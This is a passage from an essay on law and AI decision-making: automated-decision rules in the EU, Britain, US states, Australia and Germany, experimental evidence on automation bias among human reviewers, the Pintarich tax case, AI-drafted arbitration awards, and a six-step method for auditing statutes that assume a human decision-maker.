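| Law | Trigger | Effect of a real human review beforehand | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | Takes the decision outside the Article | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and to contest the decision, in contract and consent cases |
| Britain, Articles 22A–22D | "No meaningful human involvement" | Takes the decision outside the main safeguards | Information, representations, human intervention, a chance to contest |
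| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Takes the decision outside the rules | Notice, access, and an opt-out or human appeal |
| Colorado | Technology "materially influences" the decision | No automatic exclusion | Access, correction, human review and reconsideration |
| New York City | Tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretion | Depends on how much weight the tool's output has | Notice and a published bias audit |

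Colorado's trigger is the hardest to avoid by adding a human, and it suits AI agents best because it does not depend on who took the last step. It will also cover far more decisions in which a human was really in charge, and the companies making them will pay for notices and reviews that add little. Colorado's law has not started to apply, so nobody yet knows whether companies will avoid it as successfully as employers seem to have avoided New York's.

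### The EU's attempt to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 is still in force in its original form. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal replaced the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision that a company "may" take such decisions, but only under the three existing exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to this move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

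The new wording might have mattered less than EDRi feared, since a rule that permits something "only where" a condition holds still forbids it in all other cases. The proposal had more practical effect where it stated that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would settle the old argument over the word "necessary" in favour of companies, and a bank could automate its loan refusals without asking for consent.

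Member states resisted the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early compromise in the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped it. By June a milder amendment was back. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft of its negotiating position, appears to frame the provision as a right again. It keeps the statement that a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it, and preserves the right to human intervention.

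Governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Any new Article 22 is therefore some way off, and its wording could change again. No version so far covers a decision made up of many steps.

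### Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to dealing with them. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or allocate work. The requirement applies whether the system or a human makes the final decision, so companies cannot avoid it by adding a token human.

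The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it is malfunctioning and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The Article specifically requires them to remain aware of automation bias. A separate provision requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

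These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate part of the same package. The Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

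Article 14 would help the translator by requiring a system that somebody at the bank can follow and interrupt, though unlike Article 22 it gives her no right to demand anything. An overseer who saw that the agent often classed payments from relatives' businesses as loans could correct this for every applicant, including those who would never have complained. But the Article doesn't require anyone to look at the translator's application, so a bank could comply by having one trained person watch a dashboard of several thousand applications a day.

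The Act requires humans to confirm individual results only when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, so it doesn't require anyone to confirm a loan refusal. When a system does identify someone this way, at least two competent people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

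## When a human check is real and when it is nominal

Under the AI Act, two people must verify a face match before anyone acts on it, but the Act doesn't specify how long they must look or protect them if they reject the match. Many laws that require human review leave similar gaps. A review is real only if the reviewer has the authority to change the result, the information and time to judge it, and the skill to recognise a mistake, and isn't penalised for disagreeing.

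*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) has a similar list. It argues that overseers need power over the system or its effects, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes being able to pay attention, so oversight fails this test if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, even if the overseer has a working stop button.

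Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. Suppose a benefits agency's AI agent refuses a widow's claim because it has counted her late husband's old salary as her income. Any one gap in the human review can leave the refusal in place. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary will confirm the refusal, because the summary lists the salary as the widow's. If the reviewer has the bank statements but only fifteen seconds, she will probably confirm it too. If she has an hour but no training in the income rules, she may not realise that anything is wrong. If she spots the mistake but has no power to change the result, she can only write a note. And if her manager ranks staff by how many cases they clear, she may let the refusal through.

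Even a little extra typing can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort. An agency that lets reviewers agree with one click but makes them fill in a two-page form to disagree should expect the same effect. It could instead ask for a short reason whether they agree or disagree.

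### Fourteen seconds a case

If the agency's agent decides 10,000 claims a day and a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours. The agency would need 125 reviewers, each working eight hours without a break. Five reviewers working the same hours would have 14.4 seconds per claim, which is too short to open a bank statement, though it is twelve times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal.

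The five reviewers could instead spend six minutes on each of 400 claims and leave the other 9,600 unreviewed. If the agent gets 2% of claims wrong, it makes 200 mistakes a day, and a random sample of 400 would contain about eight of them. The sample would help estimate the agent's error rate, but about 192 people would still have their claims decided wrongly.

The agency could do better by choosing the right 400 claims to review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence. An obvious choice is to send them the claims the agent is least confident about. This works only if the agent tends to be unsure when it is wrong, and it may have been quite sure about the widow's salary.

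Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need very different numbers of human reviewers, so an agency can't judge staffing needs from accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 10,000 claims at six minutes each, the first system would need 49 reviewers and the second 37.

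### Two agencies with the same override rate

Organisations often cite the override rate, the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change, as evidence that their reviewers are doing something. A rate near zero suggests the token review that the Article 22 guidelines warn against, but a system that is nearly always right would also produce a low rate.

Suppose two agencies each decide 10,000 claims a day, and their reviewers never change a correct decision.

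| | Accurate agent, attentive reviewers | Inaccurate agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's wrong decisions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of them that reviewers catch | 90% | 9% |
| Decisions overridden | 90 | 90 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 10 | 910 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 200 | 180 | 18 |

The two agencies have identical override rates, although one sends out 91 times as many wrong decisions as the other. The difference shows up in the last row, which covers seeded cases. A seeded case is a decision that the agency knows is wrong and slips into the reviewers' ordinary queue. Airports have long tested X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

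The seeded errors in the test have to resemble mistakes that the agent really makes, because catching an absurd error proves little. Some seeded cases should contain correct decisions, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Experts have to establish the right answers beforehand, and someone has to remove the seeded cases before the agency acts on them.

With 125 reviewers, each sees 80 claims a day. One seeded error per reviewer per day gives about 20 a month for each person and 2,500 for the agency. This is enough to measure the agency's catch rate precisely, but not an individual's. Someone who catches 18 out of 20 could have a true rate from about 68% to 99%, at 95% confidence. Managers should therefore be slow to discipline reviewers over a few missed seeds. Disciplining them would also encourage them to reject sound decisions to be safe.

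### What experiments on reviewers have found

The most direct evidence from errors planted in an agent's work comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

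Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. People who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task, although some of that time must have gone on the repair. Catch rates rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain part of the rise, but the result suggests that agencies should tell reviewers which seeded errors they missed.

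The advanced programmers had the code, the power to change it and no boss who might object, and they still missed 43% of the defects. The figure is rough because there were only seven of them, but it suggests that the five conditions make a real check possible without guaranteeing one, and that an organisation has to test whether one is happening.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits on 45 difficult questions about food stamps. The 31 who worked alone answered 49% correctly. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. On average, the suggestions raised accuracy to 70%. But when the chatbot was wrong, caseworkers did 18 percentage points worse than those who saw no suggestion, and on the easier questions a wrong suggestion cut accuracy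 by about two-thirds.

Caseworkers reported following the chatbot about 70% of the time, regardless of how good it was, and their opinion of its accuracy was almost unrelated to its actual accuracy. An auditor might have mistaken their rejection of the other 30% of suggestions for healthy scepticism. The experiment probably understates what caseworkers can do in practice, because the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

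In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose which job candidates to interview in 1,526 scenarios. The candidates differed in race but were matched for quality. People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had unbiased AI advice or none. When the AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience did not make people less likely to follow the AI's bias.

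The individual reviewers deserve less blame for this result than they might seem to. Because the candidates were about equally good, each recommendation was defensible by itself, and accepting it did not leave the employer with a weaker candidate. The bias became clear only across many decisions. Even a conscientious reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time lacks the information to detect it, so an employer has to look for bias in the totals.

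Medical expertise only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

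Training in AI may not solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, compared trained doctors who received some erroneous AI advice with others who received only correct advice. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the group with only correct advice scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower, although all of them were free to ignore the AI. The trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

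Presentation affects how well people check an AI's work, but the effect is hard to predict. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that community health workers followed 85% of a chatbot's correct advice and 59% of its incorrect advice in straightforward cases. With one version, Health-Dept-Bot, they followed 91% of the correct advice and only 9% of the incorrect. That is a surprisingly large improvement from a change of framing, and someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the display that people use to check an agent's work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

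Review does sometimes work. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease, with and without an AI model's help. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses, but they usually caught them, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model than without it. The cardiologists had the patient's test results in front of them and could question the model, which corrected itself when challenged. A reviewer with 14.4 seconds and a summary can't check the test results or question the model.

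### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

In these experiments, the researchers usually supplied the wrong advice and made it common enough to study. A good system makes few mistakes, so the reviewer's own errors matter more. Suppose the benefits agent gets 2% of 10,000 claims wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of those 200 mistakes, which helps 120 people, but they also wrongly change 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which harms 196. Review therefore increases the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 276.

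Review improves accuracy only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. This happens when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that they spoil. If reviewers correct 60% of the errors of a system that is wrong 10% of the time, they can spoil up to about 6.7% of its correct decisions before review lowers accuracy. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the limit is about 1.2%. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about disagreeing as the system improves, and they get less practice at catching errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, someone who reviews 80 claims a day sees a real error on average once every 12.5 working days.

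*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested clinicians on difficult kidney cases, counting an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among their top three. Clinicians scored 37.2% alone and 57.5% with AI suggestions, while GPT-5 scored 77.1% by itself. Clinicians rarely gave up a correct answer because of the AI, so most of the gap between their assisted score and GPT-5's probably came from their failure to accept good advice. The caseworkers had the same difficulty. Those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored 76%, and would have done far better by copying its answers.

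Across many tasks, the loss from adding a human is smaller. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people working with AI did moderately better than people alone, but slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. The review is therefore poor support for a law that adds a human to improve the accuracy of an AI that already does better alone.

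A stronger argument for keeping the reviewer is that she can get information the agent doesn't have. She can call the widow and ask whose salary it was. The agency could also take a second look when the reviewer and the agent disagree, instead of automatically accepting her answer. That would save many of the correct decisions she would otherwise overturn. This takes more staff time per case, so it suits an agency that sends its reviewers fewer cases.

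### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Much of this debate goes back to Green (2021), *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 laws, official guidelines and similar documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that almost none of them were based on evidence that people can do what the policies require.

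Green collected evidence that human checks on algorithms can fail. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges departed from the advice of risk-scoring software, they often did so to detain people it had recommended releasing. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how an algorithm worked sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong.

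Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about a program that predicted reoffending, but allowed judges to consult it as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green replied that a tool is pointless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that one that does change sentences should be good enough to be trusted with the job.

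He proposed that an agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A seeded test is a practical way to produce that evidence. Requiring public approval for every system could be slow, and it might delay systems that are better than the officials they assist.

Green's first objection looks a little too strong. The cardiologists did catch most of the fabrications, and Green himself cites an evaluation of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He accepted that better design and training might improve oversight but doubted they could fix it. The newer experiments mostly support his doubt about reviewers who have only the system's answer to go on. His second objection holds up better because it doesn't depend on reviewers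 being useless. Even a reviewer who catches 60% of errors gives an agency an excuse to buy a system it would otherwise have rejected.

### Humans who are there for other reasons

Crootof and colleagues agree that lawmakers often add a human carelessly, but they would not judge every human by accuracy. Several of the nine roles they identify, such as answering for a decision or showing respect, have little to do with catching errors, so a seeded test would be the wrong way to assess them. If the widow's reviewer is there to hear her out, the agency should ask whether she had a chance to speak and whether anything she said could have changed the result.

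This is a good reply to anyone who wants to remove humans wherever a machine scores higher. It gives less support for keeping the five reviewers, who have 14.4 seconds for each review and cannot listen to anyone. Accountability doesn't justify keeping them either. Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control, so a reviewer who lacks them is neither an effective check nor a fair target for blame. Blaming her would create a moral crumple zone, because the manager who hired five reviewers when the work needed 125 had far more control over the outcome.

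Slowing decisions down is the only role a human reviewer can serve with almost none of the five conditions met. If a person must spend six minutes on a claim before it can be refused, five reviewers limit the agency to 400 refusals a day, even if they never disagree with the agent. But a legislature that wants only this limit could write the number into the law, freeing the reviewers to telephone claimants.

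## Decisions reserved to a named official

The benefits agency can pass a widow's file from one reviewer to another, and the decision is still valid. Many statutes are stricter about who decides. They give a power to "the Minister", "the Commissioner" or "an authorised officer", often only if that person "is satisfied" of something, as the harbour law did with its certificates.

Naming an official settles who has to defend the decision. If a minister deports someone, Parliament can question the minister and a court knows whose reasons to examine. The words "if satisfied" also leave room for judgment, so two sensible officials could disagree about the same file. Over the past century, courts have developed rules to stop officials from handing that judgment to someone else.

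### Delegation, inquiry and dictation

No minister can personally make every decision the law assigns to the office. In *Carltona* (1943), an English court upheld the wartime requisition of a food factory even though a civil servant had made the decision. It reasoned that officials act in the minister's name and that the minister answers to Parliament for what they do.

Some powers are too serious to delegate. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from prison in the 1970s, because the order that detained him without trial was invalid. A junior minister had considered the order, but the law required the Secretary of State to do so personally.

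The official must also find out enough to decide. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) identifies *Tameside* as the leading English case. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the Education Secretary ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools instead. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The order was unlawful because he had not established whether the council could manage without them.

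An official also must not let someone else dictate the result. In 1970 a court overturned a housing minister's refusal to let a company dig gravel on farmland. The minister's policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected, so the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister.

An official who signs whatever an AI agent recommends looks much like that housing minister. However, the rule against dictation developed in response to people who pressured officials or whom officials obeyed. An official can always reply that she considered each recommendation and happened to agree, which may be true if the agent is usually right.

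### Pintarich's tax bill

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich that he owed A$1,156,787.72, about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. He had filed several years of tax returns late during a long divorce. His accountant asked the office to write off all the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation could do this if "satisfied" that, for example, special circumstances made it fair and reasonable. The Commissioner had delegated the power to a Deputy Commissioner, and Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, could use it in the Deputy's name.

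According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Celantano and Pintarich then spoke by telephone. Celantano's note recorded that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

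Celantano typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter that he did not read before it was sent. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and stated that this "payout figure" included interest. The lump sum was only about A$17,000 more than the tax.

Pintarich's bank lent him the money because of the letter, and he paid on time. The office kept sending him statements showing that he owed more interest, the first dated three days after the letter. In May 2015 it demanded another A$344,604.90, and it later told him it had issued the letter in error. A year after the demand, it agreed to waive a small part of the interest.

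Pintarich argued that the office's letter had already written off the interest and that the office could not reverse that decision. Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they ruled against him because, in their view, a decision to write off interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it, and Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The judges accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

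Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether the letter looked like a decision to the outside world. An officer with authority had sent it as part of his ordinary work, and Kerr thought nothing should have alerted Pintarich to a mistake. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. He also thought the majority's test, which came from a refugee case (AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018)), might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" because government departments already used software to make decisions in bulk.

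Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018) complained that the argument over what counts as a decision was "practically of no help" in running a modern tax system.

### Who paid for the missing thought

The tax office had chosen the template system, and its officer had sent the letter unread, but Pintarich bore the cost. The café owner would probably be bound by an agent's order for a hundred cases of coffee, because contract law is concerned with what the wholesaler saw. The court in *Pintarich* considered what the officer had thought, so the tax office was free to go back on its letter. Pintarich tried to argue that the letter was a contract, or a promise that the office could not fairly withdraw after he had relied on it, but the judges ruled that he was too late because he raised this only on appeal.

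AI agents could make it much more common for an office to disown its own letters. Celantano had at least thought about when Pintarich should pay. If an agent handled the whole correspondence, no human would reach any conclusion, and the office could use this loophole to get out of any promise that turned out to be too generous.

The majority's reasoning could in principle also help citizens, since a demand that a computer sends without human thought might not be a valid decision either. But recipients rarely know whether an officer thought about the demand. Even those who learn that no officer did may be unable to appeal, because appeal rights usually require a decision.

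The majority had a reasonable concern about public money. If a faulty template wrote off interest for 50,000 people, few taxpayers would want every letter to stand. Kerr's approach would not necessarily have made every letter binding, because Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as void and decide again. The tax office chose not to argue this. If it had, the court could have examined whether the decision was legally flawed, instead of relying on an officer's account of his own thoughts.

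### Treating the computer's decision as the official's

Australia already had statutes that avoid the need for a mental process. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. The Migration Act similarly treats certain decisions by a program as the minister's. If the program malfunctions, the minister can substitute another decision, but only one that is better for the applicant.

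A clause like the Migration Act's would stop an agency from disowning a computer's decision on the ground that nobody had thought about it. It might still not have helped Pintarich, because the tax office had set up its template to write letters, not to make decisions about interest. A deeming provision also does not make the named official decide anything. This is harmless when a program checks whether a business name is already taken. But if a minister must be "satisfied" that someone is of good character, the clause allows a decision without the judgment that the statute seems to require.

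Drafters therefore have to consider which decisions a clause should cover. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under an Act. Further guidance from the Office (2026) warns that Senate committees will check whether any of the decisions involve discretion and whether the system might apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual consideration.

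Australia still has no general law on the subject. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* explains that the Royal Commission on Robodebt called for a consistent framework. The Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their annual income across the year. A deeming provision would not have made the scheme lawful, because the calculation itself was legally wrong.

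The commission reported in July 2023. A public consultation ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, 2025, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*). In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced in September 2026, would create a mandatory framework. It is a private member's bill, and few such bills pass without government support.

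### Germany's line at discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority has discretion when the law says that it "may" do something. It has a margin of judgment when it must apply a standard that courts do not fully review, such as whether an exam answer deserves to pass.

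A separate rule lets German tax offices issue assessments automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by filling in a field on the return meant for information that the software might not handle properly. This keeps a human available with little extra work for officials, because most people have nothing unusual to report.

Under section 35a, no official decides routine cases, even nominally. An official must take part in discretionary decisions, but the section does not specify how much, which leaves room for the same token approvals that companies have tried under Article 22.

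Drawing the line at discretion also fits the risks imperfectly. Robodebt went wrong in a calculation, the kind of work German law most readily allows to be automated, though only where a statute permits it. An agent might also apply a vague standard more consistently than many separate officials would. Section 35a would then be a barrier if the aim is consistent decisions, but not if people are entitled to have a human weigh their circumstances.

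Pintarich would probably have done better in Germany, where courts generally read an official letter as the recipient could reasonably have understood it, and the law limits an authority's power to withdraw a favourable decision. These rules have little to do with automation. The tax office might still have argued that it was correcting an obvious slip, but a court would have focused much more on what Pintarich could see in the letter than on what Celantano had in mind.

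### England and Wales without a general rule

Britain also has deeming provisions. Since 1998, social security law has allowed "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make decisions that belong to the Secretary of State. This has an advantage over the Australian clauses because it connects the computer to a particular officer as well as to a minister.

Most statutes contain nothing similar. The Law Commission's *14th Programme of Law Reform* (2025) calls it a fundamental and unanswered question whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. *Carltona* might cover software, since a minister can answer to Parliament for a computer's mistakes just as for a clerk's. But the case concerned human officials, and the *Adams* ruling suggests that courts would resist extending it to decisions about someone's liberty.

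The commission plans to identify the important systems in government and the legal barriers they face, then work on solutions with particular departments. It might recommend a general legal framework, separate reforms for individual departments or a guide to good practice.

The project still seems to be at an early stage. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (June 2026) mentions it among the ten projects in the new programme but does not include it in the table of current public law work. It is also missing from the commission's *Upcoming Projects*, which lists work that has not begun. Commission staff have discussed automated decisions with officials, judges and academics, but do not appear to have published any proposals. The commission has also paused a related project on how public bodies review their own decisions. The New Zealand Law Commission is conducting a similar review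 of automated decisions by government.

Meanwhile, departments are using these systems. The Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that the charity had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making by 2025, and warns of a lack of judicial scrutiny.

Many such tools only advise an official, who then signs. Britain's new data protection safeguards do not apply if the official is meaningfully involved, so Huq turns to the duty to inquire. He argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. This duty would be easier to enforce than the test in *Pintarich*, because a court could look for test results and records of known errors instead of trying to establish what the official was thinking.

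Courts interfere only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, so a department that had read a short assurance from the supplier might pass. Paul Craig, a leading writer on administrative law, doubts that this standard is enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard already demands more as an official relies more on the system, because information about the system's reliability becomes more central to the decision. Huq's approach would be easier for a judge to adopt because it needs no new test, but Craig's would do more for a person affected by the decision if the department had asked a few questions and accepted weak answers.

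### An arbitrator who starts from an AI's draft

Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the parties choose someone to decide their dispute and agree to be bound by the result. The law often assumes the arbitrator is human. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, and under England's Arbitration Act 1996 an arbitrator's authority is "personal" and ends when the arbitrator dies.

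In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, it covers only low-value cases for now, but the association plans to extend it to larger claims and other industries. Both parties must agree to use it.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a procedure in which the AI summarises each side's case and the parties check the summaries. The AI then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. The association says this is "the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's".

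Formally, that is right, and the arbitrator is better placed than the benefits reviewers because the parties have corrected the summaries and the arbitrator can read the original documents. Mayer Brown (2025) suggests that checking the summaries also reassures parties, who often feel that a judge or arbitrator has not understood them. But even a perfect summary of both arguments does not show that the AI weighed them correctly.

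The arbitrator still makes the decision if she reads the documents and forms her own view before using the draft, and the AI saves her some writing. If she instead starts with a well-organised draft and looks for mistakes, she is in much the same position as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions. The association reports savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time in early testing, but it does not say how often arbitrators change the draft's outcome.

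The parties never see the AI's draft. This is understandable, since a company that won in the draft and lost in the award would probably complain. But without the draft, the losing side cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the reasoning or only made minor corrections.

Arbitrators' use of human assistants has raised a similar problem. When Russia challenged awards of about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, it argued that the tribunal's assistant had written much of the text. A Dutch appeal court rejected this objection in 2020. It treated the arbitrators as responsible for awards they had adopted as their own. A court that took the same view of an AI's draft would probably uphold the award unless there was evidence that the arbitrator had not considered the case.

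Arbitration in which the human does little is easier to accept than a tax office letter that no official has read, because the parties consent to it. Two builders who want a quick answer to a £20,000 dispute can choose such a process. They could even agree by contract to follow an AI's answer with no arbitrator at all, but a court could then refuse to treat that answer as an arbitral award. The builders might therefore lose the benefit of the New York Convention, under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce such awards.

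## How to audit a body of law

An audit is meant to find laws that would fail without a human decision-maker before AI agents act under them. Police in San Bruno discovered such a problem only after they had stopped a car and found no driver to ticket. The auditor reads a body of law with particular AI agents in mind and lists which provisions would fail, how they would fail and what might repair them. The audit has six steps, which two people can follow separately before comparing their lists.

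1. Fix the text and the deployments. Choose a body of law small enough to read in full, and include its definitions, the regulations and forms that go with it, and any general statute that explains words like "person". Then list a few deployments in concrete terms. An auditor can test a clause against "an agent that watches car-park cameras and orders tow trucks", but not against "AI in parking".
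2. Search for words that suggest a human, using the list below. A hit only means that someone should read the clause carefully. Someone also has to read the whole text, because some assumptions leave no trace in the wording.
3. Apply the substitution test, which means putting the agent in the human's place and asking who is bound, what is lost and who answers for it. The last answer should identify a particular person or company. The Law Commission lists seven stages in building and running an AI system, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system, and a different company may handle each, so "the AI company" is too vague.
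4. Record the purpose the human served and the likely failure. Old debates and court cases may reveal the purpose, and so may the people who do the job. If the purpose remains unclear, record that too.
5. Rank the failures. Score each from 1 to 3 for the harm it would do, how likely it is and how soon agents will do the act, then multiply the scores. A harmful and likely failure scores 27 if agents are about to do the act, but only 9 if they are years away from it.
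6. Propose a repair, then apply the substitution test to the repaired clause.

| What the rule takes for granted | Words to search for |
|---|---|
| A human in a particular role | he, she, individual, officer, driver, licensed |
| Senses | see, look, inspect, visible, hear |
| A mind | believes, satisfied, knowingly, in good faith |
| A body | carry, attend, hand, foot |
| Human weaknesses | fit, sober, rested, hours of work |
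| Something to lose | imprisonment, disqualification, good character |
| Slowness | No reliable words; check fees, deadlines, staffing and missing limits |

### A licence to tow cars

Suppose a city licenses the people who order the removal of cars from private car parks. Its rule has five clauses:

> 1. No person shall order the removal of a vehicle unless he holds a licence, which the council may grant only to an individual who has passed its examination.
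> 2. A licence holder shall look at the vehicle before ordering its removal, and shall order it only if he believes that the vehicle is parked without permission.
> 3. A licence holder who orders a removal knowing that the vehicle is parked with permission commits an offence punishable by six months' imprisonment.
> 4. The landowner shall compensate the driver of a vehicle wrongly removed, whether or not he was at fault.
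> 5. The owner of a removed vehicle may appeal to the council, which shall decide the appeal within seven days. The vehicle shall stay in the pound until then.

Four attendants walk around the car parks and order 40 removals a day. A company now offers landowners an agent that watches the cameras and orders removals, and the company expects the agent to order 400 a day. This is the only deployment on the auditor's list.

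Clause 1 resembles the truck rules, which required a licence only if a person drove. If the agent orders the removal, arguably no person does, so nobody needs a licence. But a court might decide that the company orders it. The company would then need a licence but could not get one, because the council may license only individuals. The auditor should record both readings, the first as a loophole and the second as a barrier.

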